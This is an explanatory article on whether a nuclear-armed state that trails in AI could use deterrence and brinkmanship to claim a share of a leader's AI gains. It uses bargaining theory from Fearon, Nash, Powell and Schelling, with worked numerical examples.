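# Can a lagging nuclear power use its deterrent to claim a share of AI gains?

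## What does a lagging nuclear power have to bargain with?

Nuclear bargaining over artificial intelligence (AI) becomes a practical concern when one state is far ahead of its rivals in AI but at least one of them can still destroy its cities. Suppose AI takes over more and more of the research, engineering and factory work in one country, the leading state. Its economy starts to grow faster than any other country's can, and its technology and armed forces improve too. The extra output, technology and military power are the AI gains. A second country, the lagging state, has nuclear weapons but trails in AI and gets little of these gains. After some years it is poor by comparison and has no hope of winning an ordinary war against the leader, but its missiles can still reach the leader's cities in about half an hour. Can it use them to demand a share of the gains?

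Nuclear states already coexist with much richer rivals. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea. Neither advantage has secured much obedience from the poorer state on matters it cares about. Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, expect a lead in AI to have the same limit as long as nuclear deterrence holds.

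### Weapons that survive a first strike

A threat to destroy cities is worth little if the other side can destroy the weapons first. The lagging state therefore needs a survivable deterrent, meaning that enough of its nuclear forces would survive any first strike to do unacceptable damage in reply (a second strike). For this purpose, hiding places matter more than the total number of warheads.

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks radar, so an attacker mostly has to listen for them. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another underwater. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, so an attacker who finds all but one submarine has gained very little.

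Crews move mobile missiles between hiding places on large trucks, parking them under bridges, in tunnels or beneath netting, and can choose cloudy nights to move. An attacker has to find every truck and hit them all within minutes or hours, and decoys that look and move like launchers add to the number of targets. Missiles in silos can't move, but the silos are hardened against attack and a state can build many of them. Spreading warheads across several kinds of launcher adds further protection because no single method of attack can reach them all. The United States uses submarines, silos and bombers, Russia and China also use road-mobile missiles, and Britain relies on submarines alone.

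Many ways of hiding nuclear forces are cheap and need no advanced AI. Netting over a road, for example, works as well for a poor country as for a rich one. So a state can fall far behind in AI and still keep its deterrent, unless AI one day makes it possible to find every hiding place at once. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think this is unlikely if AI progress is slow enough for rivals to respond.

How much damage counts as "unacceptable" is a political judgement, and specialists disagree about it. Most academic theorists hold that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's warheads got through, the result would be so terrible that the exact number would hardly matter. American war planners have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A state that only wants to be left alone can probably ignore this dispute, but it matters to a state that wants a share of AI gains, because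 the size of the threatened loss affects what the other side would give up to avoid it.

### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence is the use of a threat to stop someone from doing something. North Korea is the clearest modern example. Its economy is tiny, and its population is less than half of South Korea's and 7 percent of America's. The political scientist James Fearon points out in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that in earlier times such a state would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a great-power ally. North Korea's nuclear weapons now protect it from invasion without such an ally because, as Fearon argues from the work of the strategist Thomas Schelling, a nuclear state can strike an enemy's population without first defeating the enemy's army. Size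 and wealth therefore matter much less for defence than they used to.

Compellence is a threat meant to make someone do something, such as pay, share or withdraw. The United States and Israel have tried it on Iran, aiming to destroy its nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its nuclear programme. They have not succeeded so far, according to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, even though conditions were fairly favourable: both states have nuclear weapons and Iran has none. One case proves little, but it shows why compellence is harder than deterrence. North Korea's threat succeeds as long as its enemies do nothing, whereas Iran would have to give up something valuable, in public, because its enemies told it to.

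### What the lagging state might ask for

The mildest demand is for permission to use the leading state's best models and to buy the chips that train and run them. American export controls now restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes Chinese efforts to evade the controls by smuggling chips and remotely using hardware in other countries. A nuclear-armed state could instead demand an end to the controls.

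The value of access depends on how far behind the state is. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained network. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by only four months on average, so access to models alone would currently gain the state a few months. Access to chips would help more because, according to Brookings, shortages of capital and compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI) hold Chinese laboratories back. The drawback for the lagging state is that the leader can later withdraw access by closing accounts or stopping shipments.

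A bolder demand is for the means of producing AI: chipmaking equipment, the weights of the leading models, the methods for training them, and perhaps the engineers with the expertise to use them. With these, the lagging state could build its own AI and might catch up. The leading state could not take back know-how once another country had learned it, so it would permanently give up part of its lead.

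Finally, the leading state could pay cash, hand over shares in its AI companies, or supply goods at low prices. It could fund this from its new growth and keep its technology to itself. The lagging state would be richer but no closer to the frontier, and it would depend on the leading state to keep paying.

### Who leads and who lags in late 2026

The United States leads in AI, and China is second. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many test results, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

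Tests during 2026 suggest a similar gap. In April, CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for evaluating AI, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December, a gap of about six months. On hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched an American model only four months older.

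The gap also varies with the skill tested and how it is measured. When British and American government testers set Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to attack a simulated company network in July, it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Stanford University's AI Index found that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March, as Business Today (2026) reported. Both findings can be true, because rivals can have similar scores and still reach each level several months apart. Indexes also differ in the gap they show. On one where Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46 or 47, the leading closed models were 11 to 12 points ahead in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot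 AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

It is harder to say whether the gap will grow or shrink. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warns that it may grow to as much as nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) puts more weight on the number of strong laboratories, with dozens in China compared to three American leaders.

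Lagging is a matter of degree, and China is currently behind by some months, which is far from the scenario of one economy leaving another behind. The gap in compute looks larger than the gap in model quality. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that found the United States held about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 percent. If AI labour comes to drive growth, the number of chips a country has will determine how much of that labour it can use, so a ratio of five to one could matter more than a half-year lag in model quality.

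These model comparisons are between American and Chinese systems and don't include Russia, but the compute figures put a ceiling on Russia's share. The United States and China hold all but about 12 percent of compute, and Russia shares that remainder with Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and the rest of the world.

The order is quite different in nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use. Russia had about 4,400 of the stockpiled warheads. Russia and the United States together had 83 percent, which implies roughly 3,700 for the United States. China had about 620, up from 600 a year earlier. The other six states (Britain, France, India, Pakistan, North Korea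 and Israel) had about a thousand in total.

These estimates have become less certain since February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired and the official declarations made under it ended. China still stores most of its warheads away from their missiles, but it may now keep up to 34 ready with operational units, and it already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. Kristensen and Korda interpret the new deployments and the early-warning system China is developing as an effort to strengthen its second-strike capability.

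Eight of the nine nuclear-armed states lag the United States in AI. Britain and France are its allies and have little reason to threaten it. Russia comes closest to the scenario. It has the world's largest usable arsenal and at most a small share of the world's compute. China has about a seventh as many usable warheads as Russia but is far stronger in AI, so it needs a settlement less for now, though it might want one if its gap with the United States grew.

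### The puzzle

A nuclear deterrent has worked well for protecting what a state already has: its territory, government, and independence. To get a share of AI gains, a lagging state must use its deterrent to acquire something it does not yet have.

A lagging nuclear power could plausibly use its deterrent to claim a share of AI gains. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, compares a conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the outcome. A conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the prize can outbid a stronger opponent, and a state that expects to be permanently poor and weak may care a great deal. The leading state has more to lose with every year of growth, and a payment might take only part of its new income.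 The lagging state would not have to threaten a deliberate attack, because a demand that raises the danger of war already makes refusal dangerous.

The case against is that the leading state has a deterrent too, so if the lagging state carried out its threat, it would invite its own destruction over money or machines. The side that holds the thing in dispute also tends to care more about it, and the leading state holds the AI gains. Fearon's example is Kim Jong Un, who plausibly cares more about keeping power than any foreign government cares about removing him. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and a vastly larger economy, but these have given it no noticeable ability to make Kim stop building nuclear weapons. It is not obvious why a weaker state would do better at compelling a stronger one.

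That comparison is imperfect, though. Kim may see his weapons as essential to survival, but a few percent of a fast-growing economy is hardly essential to the leading state's survival. The chip factories and model weights that keep it ahead might well be. The leading state could therefore resist a demand for money much less than a demand for the means to build advanced AI, even if the same missiles backed both.

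## How large a share could a threat of war secure?

Political scientists usually analyse a demand backed by force with a bargaining model from the 1990s. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states ever fight when both sides lose something by it. The two sides could have agreed beforehand on whatever division the war ends in and avoided the losses from fighting. So some deal should exist that both prefer to war, and the model shows roughly how much each side could hope to get from one.

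### The bargaining range

In an example without nuclear weapons, two states dispute a prize worth 100, which could be the AI gains, and the winner of a war would take all of it. The lagging state has a 30 percent chance of winning, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 by fighting.

For the lagging state, war is worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 on average, so it should reject any offer below 20. For the leading state, war is worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 on average, so it would rather give up anything less than 40 than fight. Both states therefore do better than war under any division that gives the lagging state between 20 and 40, which is called the bargaining range. If *p* is the lagging state's chance of winning, and *a* and *b* are the costs of war to the lagging and leading states as fractions of the prize, the range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. Its width is *a* + *b*, so a costlier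 war makes more divisions acceptable to both states.

The result needs only a few assumptions. Both states accept that there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Neither likes gambling, so each would take half the prize for certain over a coin toss for all of it. The prize can also be divided finely enough that some split falls inside the range. Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the prize, so a state that cares little about the prize has high costs even if the fighting would do little damage.

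A lagging state that currently gets nothing is outside the range and would gain by fighting. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell 1996) calls such a bargainer dissatisfied, meaning that it expects more from an imposed settlement than from talks in which nobody can use force. In Powell's model, the satisfied side in effect makes a final offer, and the dissatisfied side accepts it or fights. If the leading state knew its rival's costs exactly, it would offer 20 or slightly more. If it had to guess those costs, it might offer too little, and the rival would fight.

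Fearon gives three reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach a deal that both sides would prefer to war. One is that each government has private information about its own forces and resolve, and a reason to exaggerate them to get better terms. Suppose the lagging state thinks its chance of winning is 60 percent, while the leading state puts its own chance at 80 percent. The lagging state will then accept no less than 50 and the leading state will give at most 30, so no deal is acceptable to both.

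The second reason is a commitment problem, in which one side would gain by breaking the deal later and cannot bind itself now to keep it. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's model to a race for superintelligence and treats this as the more serious of the two dangers.

Finally, the thing in dispute may be impossible to divide. Fearon finds this the least convincing of the three explanations, because states can usually add money, link the dispute to other issues, take turns or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. When leaders can't divide something, the obstacle is usually domestic politics. The Franco-Prussian War began with a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and nobody proposed that the two candidates take turns.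 Model weights are also hard to divide, but a government that won't hand them over can still offer money.

### When war leaves nothing to win

The LessWrong essay suggests that rational states should split the stakes roughly in proportion to military strength. In the example above, this would give the lagging state about 30, the middle of the range, but the rule doesn't carry over to nuclear war.

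Suppose that war would leave both states with nothing. The chance of winning no longer matters, and each state would prefer any positive share, however small, to war. The bargaining range now stretches from 0 to 100. It includes an even split as well as a split of 99 to 1 in either direction, and Fearon's model does not determine which split they would agree on.

The wide bargaining range also helps each side less than it might seem. The leading state would give up almost anything to avoid an otherwise certain war, but the lagging state would settle for almost nothing rather than start one, and each government knows this about the other.

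In Powell's model, if neither side would do better by fighting than by talking, the two bargain as if fighting were not an option. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes the same result for bargainers who can walk away and take their best alternative. The alternative affects the terms only if it is better than the deal they would get anyway. For example, a job candidate gains nothing by mentioning a rival offer that pays less than the employer has already proposed. A war that leaves the lagging state with nothing is no better than the deal it would get anyway, so threatening to start one deliberately should gain it nothing.

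War can also come without anyone choosing it. Binmore and colleagues treat this case separately, as one where an outside event may end the talks for good after each refusal. Because both sides fear this, the risk changes what each will accept. How large a payment it could justify depends on what each side expects if the talks fail, which is the starting point of John Nash's bargaining theory.

### Nash's solution

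Nash worked out the core of the theory as an undergraduate, in a paper for a course in international economics, according to Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*. The published version, Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagines two highly rational people of equal bargaining skill who know each other's preferences. Nash set out four conditions that a reasonable agreement between them should meet:

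- It should not depend on the units in which each person's satisfaction is measured.
- No other available agreement should be better for both.
- Removing options that they would not have chosen should not change the outcome.
- If their positions are identical, they should get equal amounts.

Only one rule meets all four. The bargainers choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains, with each person's gain measured from the no-deal outcome (what that person expects if they fail to agree). If they can pay each other in money and each values money in proportion to the amount, the rule gives each of them, in Nash's words, "the same money profit".

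The 1950 paper assumes that people cannot affect each other's welfare without consent, so the worst that can happen is that no trade takes place. That assumption fails for nuclear states, which can do each other great harm. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the theory to threats. Each side first commits to what it will do if the talks fail. Together these threats determine the no-deal outcome, or threat point, and the two sides then share the gain from avoiding it.

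Suppose now that the leading state has wealth of 150, including its AI gains, and the lagging state has 20. War would leave both with zero. The lagging state demands a transfer, *T*, and both believe that a refusal would lead to war with probability *q*.

If there is no deal, the leading state expects 150(1 − *q*) and the lagging state expects 20(1 − *q*). With a deal they have 150 − *T* and 20 + *T* for certain. The gains from agreeing are therefore:

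- leading state: 150*q* − *T*
- lagging state: 20*q* + *T*

These add up to 170*q* whatever the transfer is, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

*T* = *q*(150 − 20)/2 = 65*q*.

| Believed chance that refusal leads to war | No-deal outcome (leading, lagging) | Transfer | Wealth after the deal (leading, lagging) |
|---|---|---|---|
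| 0 | 150, 20 | 0 | 150, 20 |
| 2% | 147, 19.6 | 1.3 | 148.7, 21.3 |
| 10% | 135, 18 | 6.5 | 143.5, 26.5 |
| 50% | 75, 10 | 32.5 | 117.5, 52.5 |
| 100% | 0, 0 | 65 | 85, 85 |

At 2 percent, the leading state would lose 3 on average by refusing, so it is better off handing over 1.3. The lagging state receives the 1.3 and avoids an expected loss of 0.4. Each state is 1.7 better off than with no deal.

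In the bottom row, a state with less than a seventh of its rival's wealth ends up level with it. This result looks absurd, but it follows from the 1953 theory if the lagging state can truly bind itself to fight. When wealth can change hands freely, the split depends only on how far apart the two states would be without a deal. The leading state would be 130 ahead in peace but not ahead at all after a war, so the lagging state threatens war. The leading state cannot restore its advantage with a counter-threat, because a second threat of destruction adds nothing to the first.

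All of this assumes that states can bind themselves. Kuhn and colleagues say the theory applies to games in which players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. Governments can't easily make either. Binmore and colleagues, following Schelling, doubt that bargainers can often make such commitments, and note that an opponent can dismiss a threat as bombast unless carrying it out would be in the threatener's interest. So the theory gives 65 for an irrevocable threat and nothing for a threat that the lagging state would not want to carry out. Results between these two depend on *q*, and what could make a positive *q* believable is a separate problem.

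A different model of destruction supports the figure at the top of the range, 85 each. In Nash's game, a side carries out its threat only if talks fail for good. In Dasgupta and Maskin's *Bargaining and Destructive Power* (2007), each side can destroy some of the possible agreements while talks continue, starting with those its opponent likes best. When both sides have equal power to destroy, this model usually gives a different split from Nash's. Here it gives the same split because every unit one side gives up goes to the other, and both get zero if there is no deal.

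### How a yearly risk adds up

The probability *q* covers the whole dispute, so it can be much larger than the risk in any one year. Binmore and colleagues show how to combine the risk of breakdown with the bargainers' impatience. Adapted to this case, *q* equals the yearly risk of war divided by the sum of that risk and the rate at which the two states discount the future. (In their own set-up a breakdown is better for both sides than endless disagreement, whereas here it is far worse, but the weights are the same.)

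Suppose both states value next year's income about 4 percent less than this year's. If a standoff carries a 1 percent yearly risk of war, *q* is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent, and the transfer is 13. If the yearly risk is 0.1 percent, *q* is about 2.4 percent and the transfer is about 1.6. The transfer is larger when governments are more patient, because they care more about the later years in which war could still come.

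This calculation assumes that the standoff would otherwise continue indefinitely and that paying would end the risk of war completely. If paying only reduced the risk, only the reduction would count towards *q*.

### What raises or lowers the payment

Beliefs about the no-deal outcome have by far the largest effect on the transfer. With both states' wealth fixed, raising *q* from zero to one raises the transfer from nothing to 65. Doubling the lagging state's wealth to 40 only lowers the transfer from 65*q* to 55*q*. A government deciding whether to pay would therefore learn more from studying how a refusal might lead to war than from measuring its rival's economy.

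For a given *q*, the lagging state receives a larger transfer as it falls further behind. If the leading state grows from 150 to 300 while the lagging state stays at 20, the transfer rises from 65*q* to 140*q*. The richer state has more to lose in the same war, so it will pay more to avoid it. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, uses a similar idea to explain why bargainers tend towards even splits. Whoever has the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough.

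However, the burden on the leading state stays small. As the gap widens, the transfer approaches half of *q* as a share of the leading state's wealth but never exceeds it. At a *q* of 2 percent, the leading state would never pay more than 1 percent of its wealth. Even this could be a large sum for a much poorer country. If the leading state's wealth reached 1,500, the transfer would be 14.8, nearly three quarters of the lagging state's own wealth.

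A nuclear threat puts all of the leading state's wealth at risk, so the formula treats wealth from AI like any other wealth. Suppose 50 of the 150 came from AI. Before AI, the leading state would have had 100, and the same threat would have been worth 40*q*. AI therefore raises the threat's value by 25*q*, which is half of *q* times the AI gains. If *q* is 2 percent, the lagging state's extra claim is 1 percent of those gains.

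If the model is right, it should also describe rich and poor nuclear states today. Assuming American and Russian wealth have the same 15-to-1 ratio as the two economies, the formula gives a transfer of 7*q* times Russia's wealth. Even if *q* were only 2 percent, this would be 14 percent of Russia's wealth. The United States pays Russia nothing on that scale. Either *q* is normally very close to zero or governments don't bargain as Nash described, and both are probably true to some extent.

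### If the assumptions fail

The assumption of total loss matters a lot. More generally, the transfer is *q* times half the difference between what the leading state and the lagging state would lose in a war, so it depends directly on whether the leading state would lose two cities or twenty. If the leading state would lose 60 of its 150 and the lagging state all of its 20, the transfer falls from 65*q* to 20*q*. If the leading state would lose only 15, the transfer becomes negative, and the lagging state would pay the leading state for peace.

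If both sides would lose equally from a war, the transfer would be zero, however large the losses. A government might see the losses as equal if it regards the end of its own country as equally terrible at any level of wealth. Measuring the losses in wealth favours the lagging state because it counts the richer country's destruction as the greater loss.

Risk neutrality means that each state cares only about its average wealth. Real governments probably fear losing everything more than this implies. A simple way to model their caution is to value wealth by its square root, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. With *q* at 2 percent, the transfer rises from 1.3 to about 2.8 if only the leading state is cautious, and falls to about 1.1 if only the lagging state is. If both are cautious, it is about 2.5, because both dread total loss far more than they mind a small payment.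 The transfer remains modest in every case, but a state gets a worse deal when it is visibly more afraid than the other side.

The formula also assumes that the lagging state receives the full value of whatever the leading state gives up. This is roughly true of money but may not be true of technology, because handing it over could also make the leading state lose its lead. If the leading state lost two units for each unit the lagging state gained, the lagging state would get only 27.5*q*. On these numbers, a lagging state that mainly wants to be richer does better to ask for money than for technology.

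### When sharing also pays the leading state

The payments discussed so far only move wealth from one state to the other and help avoid a war. Other kinds of sharing also create wealth. If the leading state sells access to its models, for example, firms in the lagging state become more productive and the seller earns revenue. Powell's model allows for agreements that increase the total as well as divide it.

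Suppose a trade in AI services would raise the two states' combined wealth from 170 to 190. Without a threat, Nash's rule splits the extra 20 evenly, leaving the leading state with 160 and the lagging state with 30. If refusing the lagging state's demands would also bring a probability *q* of war, the lagging state gets 30 + 65*q* and the leading state 160 − 65*q*. The lagging state gains the same 65*q* from the threat as it would without the trade.

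When *q* is small, the lagging state gains far more from the trade than from the threat. The trade brings in 10, while a 2 percent risk of war brings in 1.3. The threat would have to raise *q* to about 15 percent to be worth as much. Below that level, the leading state also ends up with more than its original 150, so its government could defend the agreement at home as profitable.

Making the threat could leave the lagging state worse off if it endangered the trade. If the threat lowered the chance of a trade agreement by more than about 13 percentage points, the expected loss would exceed the 1.3 that the state could gain from a 2 percent risk of war. A lagging state with something to sell, or a large market to open, would usually do better to offer that first.

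The leading state may still refuse a profitable trade if it fears that the lagging state will use its new AI to catch up and then demand more. The relevant gain is then the commercial gain minus the harm the leading state expects from a stronger rival. If that expected harm exceeds 20, the trade produces no joint gain in this example, unless the lagging state values its new strength enough to make up the difference.

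## Can a threat of nuclear war over economic gains be believed?

A lagging state that started a nuclear war over a refused payment would destroy itself for money, so the leading state can refuse to pay and expect no attack.

All threats have some of this weakness, as Ellsberg explained in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture published in 1968. The victim can comply or resist, and the threatener can then accept that choice or punish it, but punishing usually hurts the threatener too. According to *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes on strategy, a threat is a burden to its maker when it fails, unlike a promise, which is a burden when it succeeds.

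Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat more plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it loses if it backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational (or actually be irrational, like Hitler). The leader of a lagging state could put up a forfeit by promising the public a share of AI wealth, since dropping the demand might then mean losing office. Appearing irrational is harder to combine with a demand for money, because the leading state would have to trust the same government to keep the peace after payment.

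### Leaving something to chance

Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of war instead of war itself. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980), first published in 1960, he called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Although a state can't believably promise to destroy itself, it can believably do something that has a small chance of destroying both sides. In a crisis, a crew might misread a radar signal, a commander might fire without orders, or one government might strike because it thinks the other is about to.

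Pressing a demand in this way is called brinkmanship. As Powell explains in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003), each government repeatedly faces a terrible choice between giving way and holding out a little longer, at a slightly higher risk, in the hope that its rival gives way. The crisis ends when one side finds the risk too high or when events run out of control. A government can hold out without being reckless if it dislikes backing down more than it dislikes the added risk. Powell cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of the Cuban missile crisis, which found that leading officials believed nuclear war could start without either side deliberately choosing it. They accepted some risk of war and used that risk to influence Soviet actions.

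These risks add up. If each round of a crisis carries a 2 percent chance of war, ten rounds carry a chance of about 18 percent. Leaders who always expect the next round to be the last could run a much larger total risk than they would have accepted at the start.

A dispute over territory creates a risk of accidental escalation almost by itself, because the two armies meet on the disputed ground. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a 2025 article in the journal *International Organization*, models a conventional conflict, fought over an asset, that could escalate by accident into a nuclear exchange. AI gains are harder to fight over because they consist largely of data centres, know-how and income inside the leading state, where the lagging state's army can't reach them. The lagging state would have to create a confrontation somewhere else, perhaps by putting its missiles on alert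 or sending aircraft towards the leader's ships. The leader could try to avoid that confrontation and still refuse to share the gains.

*A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) presents a mathematical model of blackmail in which an aggressor demands regular payments from a victim and neither side can make binding commitments. If the aggressor can only choose between peace and all-out war, and war would hurt it, the victim pays nothing. But if the aggressor can take a visible action that carries some probability of war, the victim may pay steadily, because it expects the aggressor to take that action whenever a payment stops.

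For the threat to be believable, the aggressor must prefer risking war to losing the payments. Suppose the future payments are worth 10 in total and the aggressor would lose 20 in a war. If *p* is the probability that carrying out the threat leads to war, taking the risk makes sense when 10(1 − *p*) is at least 20*p*, so *p* can be no higher than one in three. A threat to do something more dangerous would be less believable.

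Schwarz and Sonin's historical example is Eon de Beaumont, a French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's preparations to invade Britain and demanded money from the king. Louis at first ignored the demand, because publishing all the letters would have made d'Eon a despised traitor in both countries. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with small extracts and vague hints. Each hint might have led the English to look for the letters, and Louis agreed to pay.

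The same model has another outcome, in which the victim pays nothing because it doesn't expect the aggressor to act. Payment therefore depends partly on what each side expects. The victim in this model can't make threats of its own, but a leading state with nuclear weapons could answer a risky act with another, so the limits of both sides matter.

### The most risk each side would run

A state's critical risk is the highest chance of war it would accept to win a dispute. The idea goes back to Ellsberg's lectures on blackmail, and the political scientist Glenn Snyder later used it to study international crises. Powell's *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* gave it a firmer basis in game theory by modelling a crisis between states with incomplete information.

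In the earlier example, the two states have wealth of 150 and 20. If the lagging state demands 10, it will end up with 20 by giving up or 30 by winning. The leading state will have 140 if it pays and 150 if it resists successfully. A war would leave both with nothing. At a risk *r* of war, holding out is worth 30(1 − *r*) on average to the lagging state, which is more than 20 as long as *r* is below 10/30, or 33 percent. Resisting is worth 150(1 − *r*) to the leading state, which is more than 140 as long as *r* is below 10/150, so its critical risk is 6.7 percent.

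On these numbers, the lagging state could raise the risk to 10 percent, at which point the leader would rather pay than continue. Being poorer helps the lagging state, because both states are risking everything they own over the same 10 and it owns much less.

But a nuclear war destroys more than wealth. Suppose each state also values its survival, meaning its people's lives and its existence as a country, at 1,000. The lagging state now has 1,020 if it gives up and 1,030 if it wins, so its critical risk falls to 10/1,030. The leading state's falls to 10/1,150, which leaves the lagging state with almost no advantage.

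| Value of survival to each state | Lagging state's critical risk | Leading state's critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 7.7% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.97% | 0.87% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.099% |

Both figures fall because 10 is small compared with what a war would destroy. They also move closer together, because survival is worth the same to both states and soon outweighs the difference in their wealth. The transfer formula still gives 65*q*, since survival adds the same amount to each side's loss, but neither state would be willing to raise *q* very far.

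The lagging state keeps some advantage if money matters more to it than to the leader. A payment of 10 is half of the lagging state's wealth and a fifteenth of the leader's. If each state values wealth by its square root, gaining 10 matters about 2.4 times as much to the lagging state as losing 10 does to the leader. When survival makes up nearly all of what a war would destroy, the lagging state's critical risk is also about 2.4 times as high as the leader's. That could be enough for it to win, although both states' critical risks would still be very low.

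### Bidding without knowing the other side's limit

If both governments knew which of them would accept more risk, no crisis would happen. As Powell points out, the less determined state would know that its rival could always go further, so it would do better to give way before either had run a risk. If both knew that the lagging state would accept a risk of up to 33 percent and the leading state only 6.7 percent, the leading state should concede as soon as it receives the demand.

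Crises happen when each side thinks it may be more determined than the other. If the two sides' limits were 0.97 and 0.87 percent, no intelligence service could tell which was higher, so either government might expect to win. Valuing survival could therefore make a confrontation more likely to start, though both sides would want to end it at a much lower level of danger.

Greater determination doesn't guarantee success either. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988) models a crisis in which each state is unsure of the other's limit. The state willing to run more risk sometimes lost, and higher resolve could even make a state less likely to prevail. Reducing misperception could make a crisis less stable. Giving a potential challenger a larger stake in the status quo may not make a challenge less likely, which bears on whether sharing AI gains would help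 keep the peace.

These models mostly ignore military strength. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) revises the theory because leaders in some real crises seem to have had to choose between using more force and keeping the risk low. A state that could stop its rival's provocations with little force might avoid that choice. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that threats of limited conventional success can coerce a nuclear-armed state if, among other conditions, the threatening state can achieve its military aim without escalating further than it wants. Better sensors and defences might give the leading state more such options. If it could safely turn back an aircraft or shadow a submarine, the lagging state would have to do something more dangerous to create the same risk.

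### Who cares more?

A weaker state can compete in a nuclear crisis because, in Fearon's comparison, the crisis is more like an auction than a wrestling match. Fearon notes in Kreps and colleagues that a nuclear state losing on the battlefield still has its missiles, so it can raise its bid by increasing the risk of nuclear war or by accepting limited nuclear damage. The balance of interests (how much each side cares about the dispute) then matters at least as much as the balance of conventional forces.

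Fearon applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he uses broadly for AI that does work only people could do until recently, or that people can't do at all. If a state without AGI can destroy some of an attacker's cities, invading it is dangerous, even with swarms of AI-guided drones. The state also has ways to resist coercion and extortion on "truly vital interests". But Fearon thinks AI could help its owner take marginal territory that a nuclear opponent doesn't consider vital.

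His argument is about resisting demands, but here the lagging state is making them. Even the "nuclear blackmail" that American officials feared in 2001 was a way of resisting pressure. According to Powell, then-Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld worried that hostile states would threaten American cities to stop the United States from intervening against aggression.

A payment of 10 is hardly vital to the leading state, so Fearon's argument doesn't show that it would refuse. But it could have more at stake than the payment. If it expects two other nuclear states to demand the same amount once it pays, giving in would cost it 30. With survival valued at 1,000, its critical risk would then rise from 0.87 to 2.6 percent. The lagging state's critical risk would stay at 0.97 percent because it would receive only its own 10. To win, the lagging state would need a reason to value a share at much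 more than the money it would bring.

### Could a share of growth be vital?

Being poorer than a rival does not usually threaten a state's existence. Russia and North Korea have lived with much richer opponents for decades. A lagging state might even grow richer in absolute terms by buying cheap goods designed by the leader's AI. It would be strange for it to risk its cities because another country was growing faster.

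Permanent dependence would be more serious. If the lagging state's factories, hospitals and ministries all ran on the leader's AI, a later government in the leading state could threaten to switch it off unless the lagging state changed its foreign policy. The lagging state would lose some of its freedom to refuse such demands, as well as some income. But dependence usually grows one contract at a time, and it would be hard to say which contract justified a nuclear crisis.

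The lagging state's most serious fear is conquest. The leading state may have no plans to attack today, but after 20 years of faster growth it might have the means to disarm its rival and a government that wants to. For a lagging state that believes this, a share of AI gains could be a form of defence.

The table below uses the same calculation to show how much these beliefs matter. It keeps the value of survival at 1,000 and assumes that a share worth 10 would completely remove the danger. The figure of 50 for dependence is only illustrative.

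| What the lagging state expects without a share | Its critical risk |
|---|---|
| It is poorer by 10 | 0.97% |
| It is also permanently dependent, which it counts as a loss of 50 | 5.8% |
| It is poorer by 10 and has a 1% chance of losing everything later | 2.0% |
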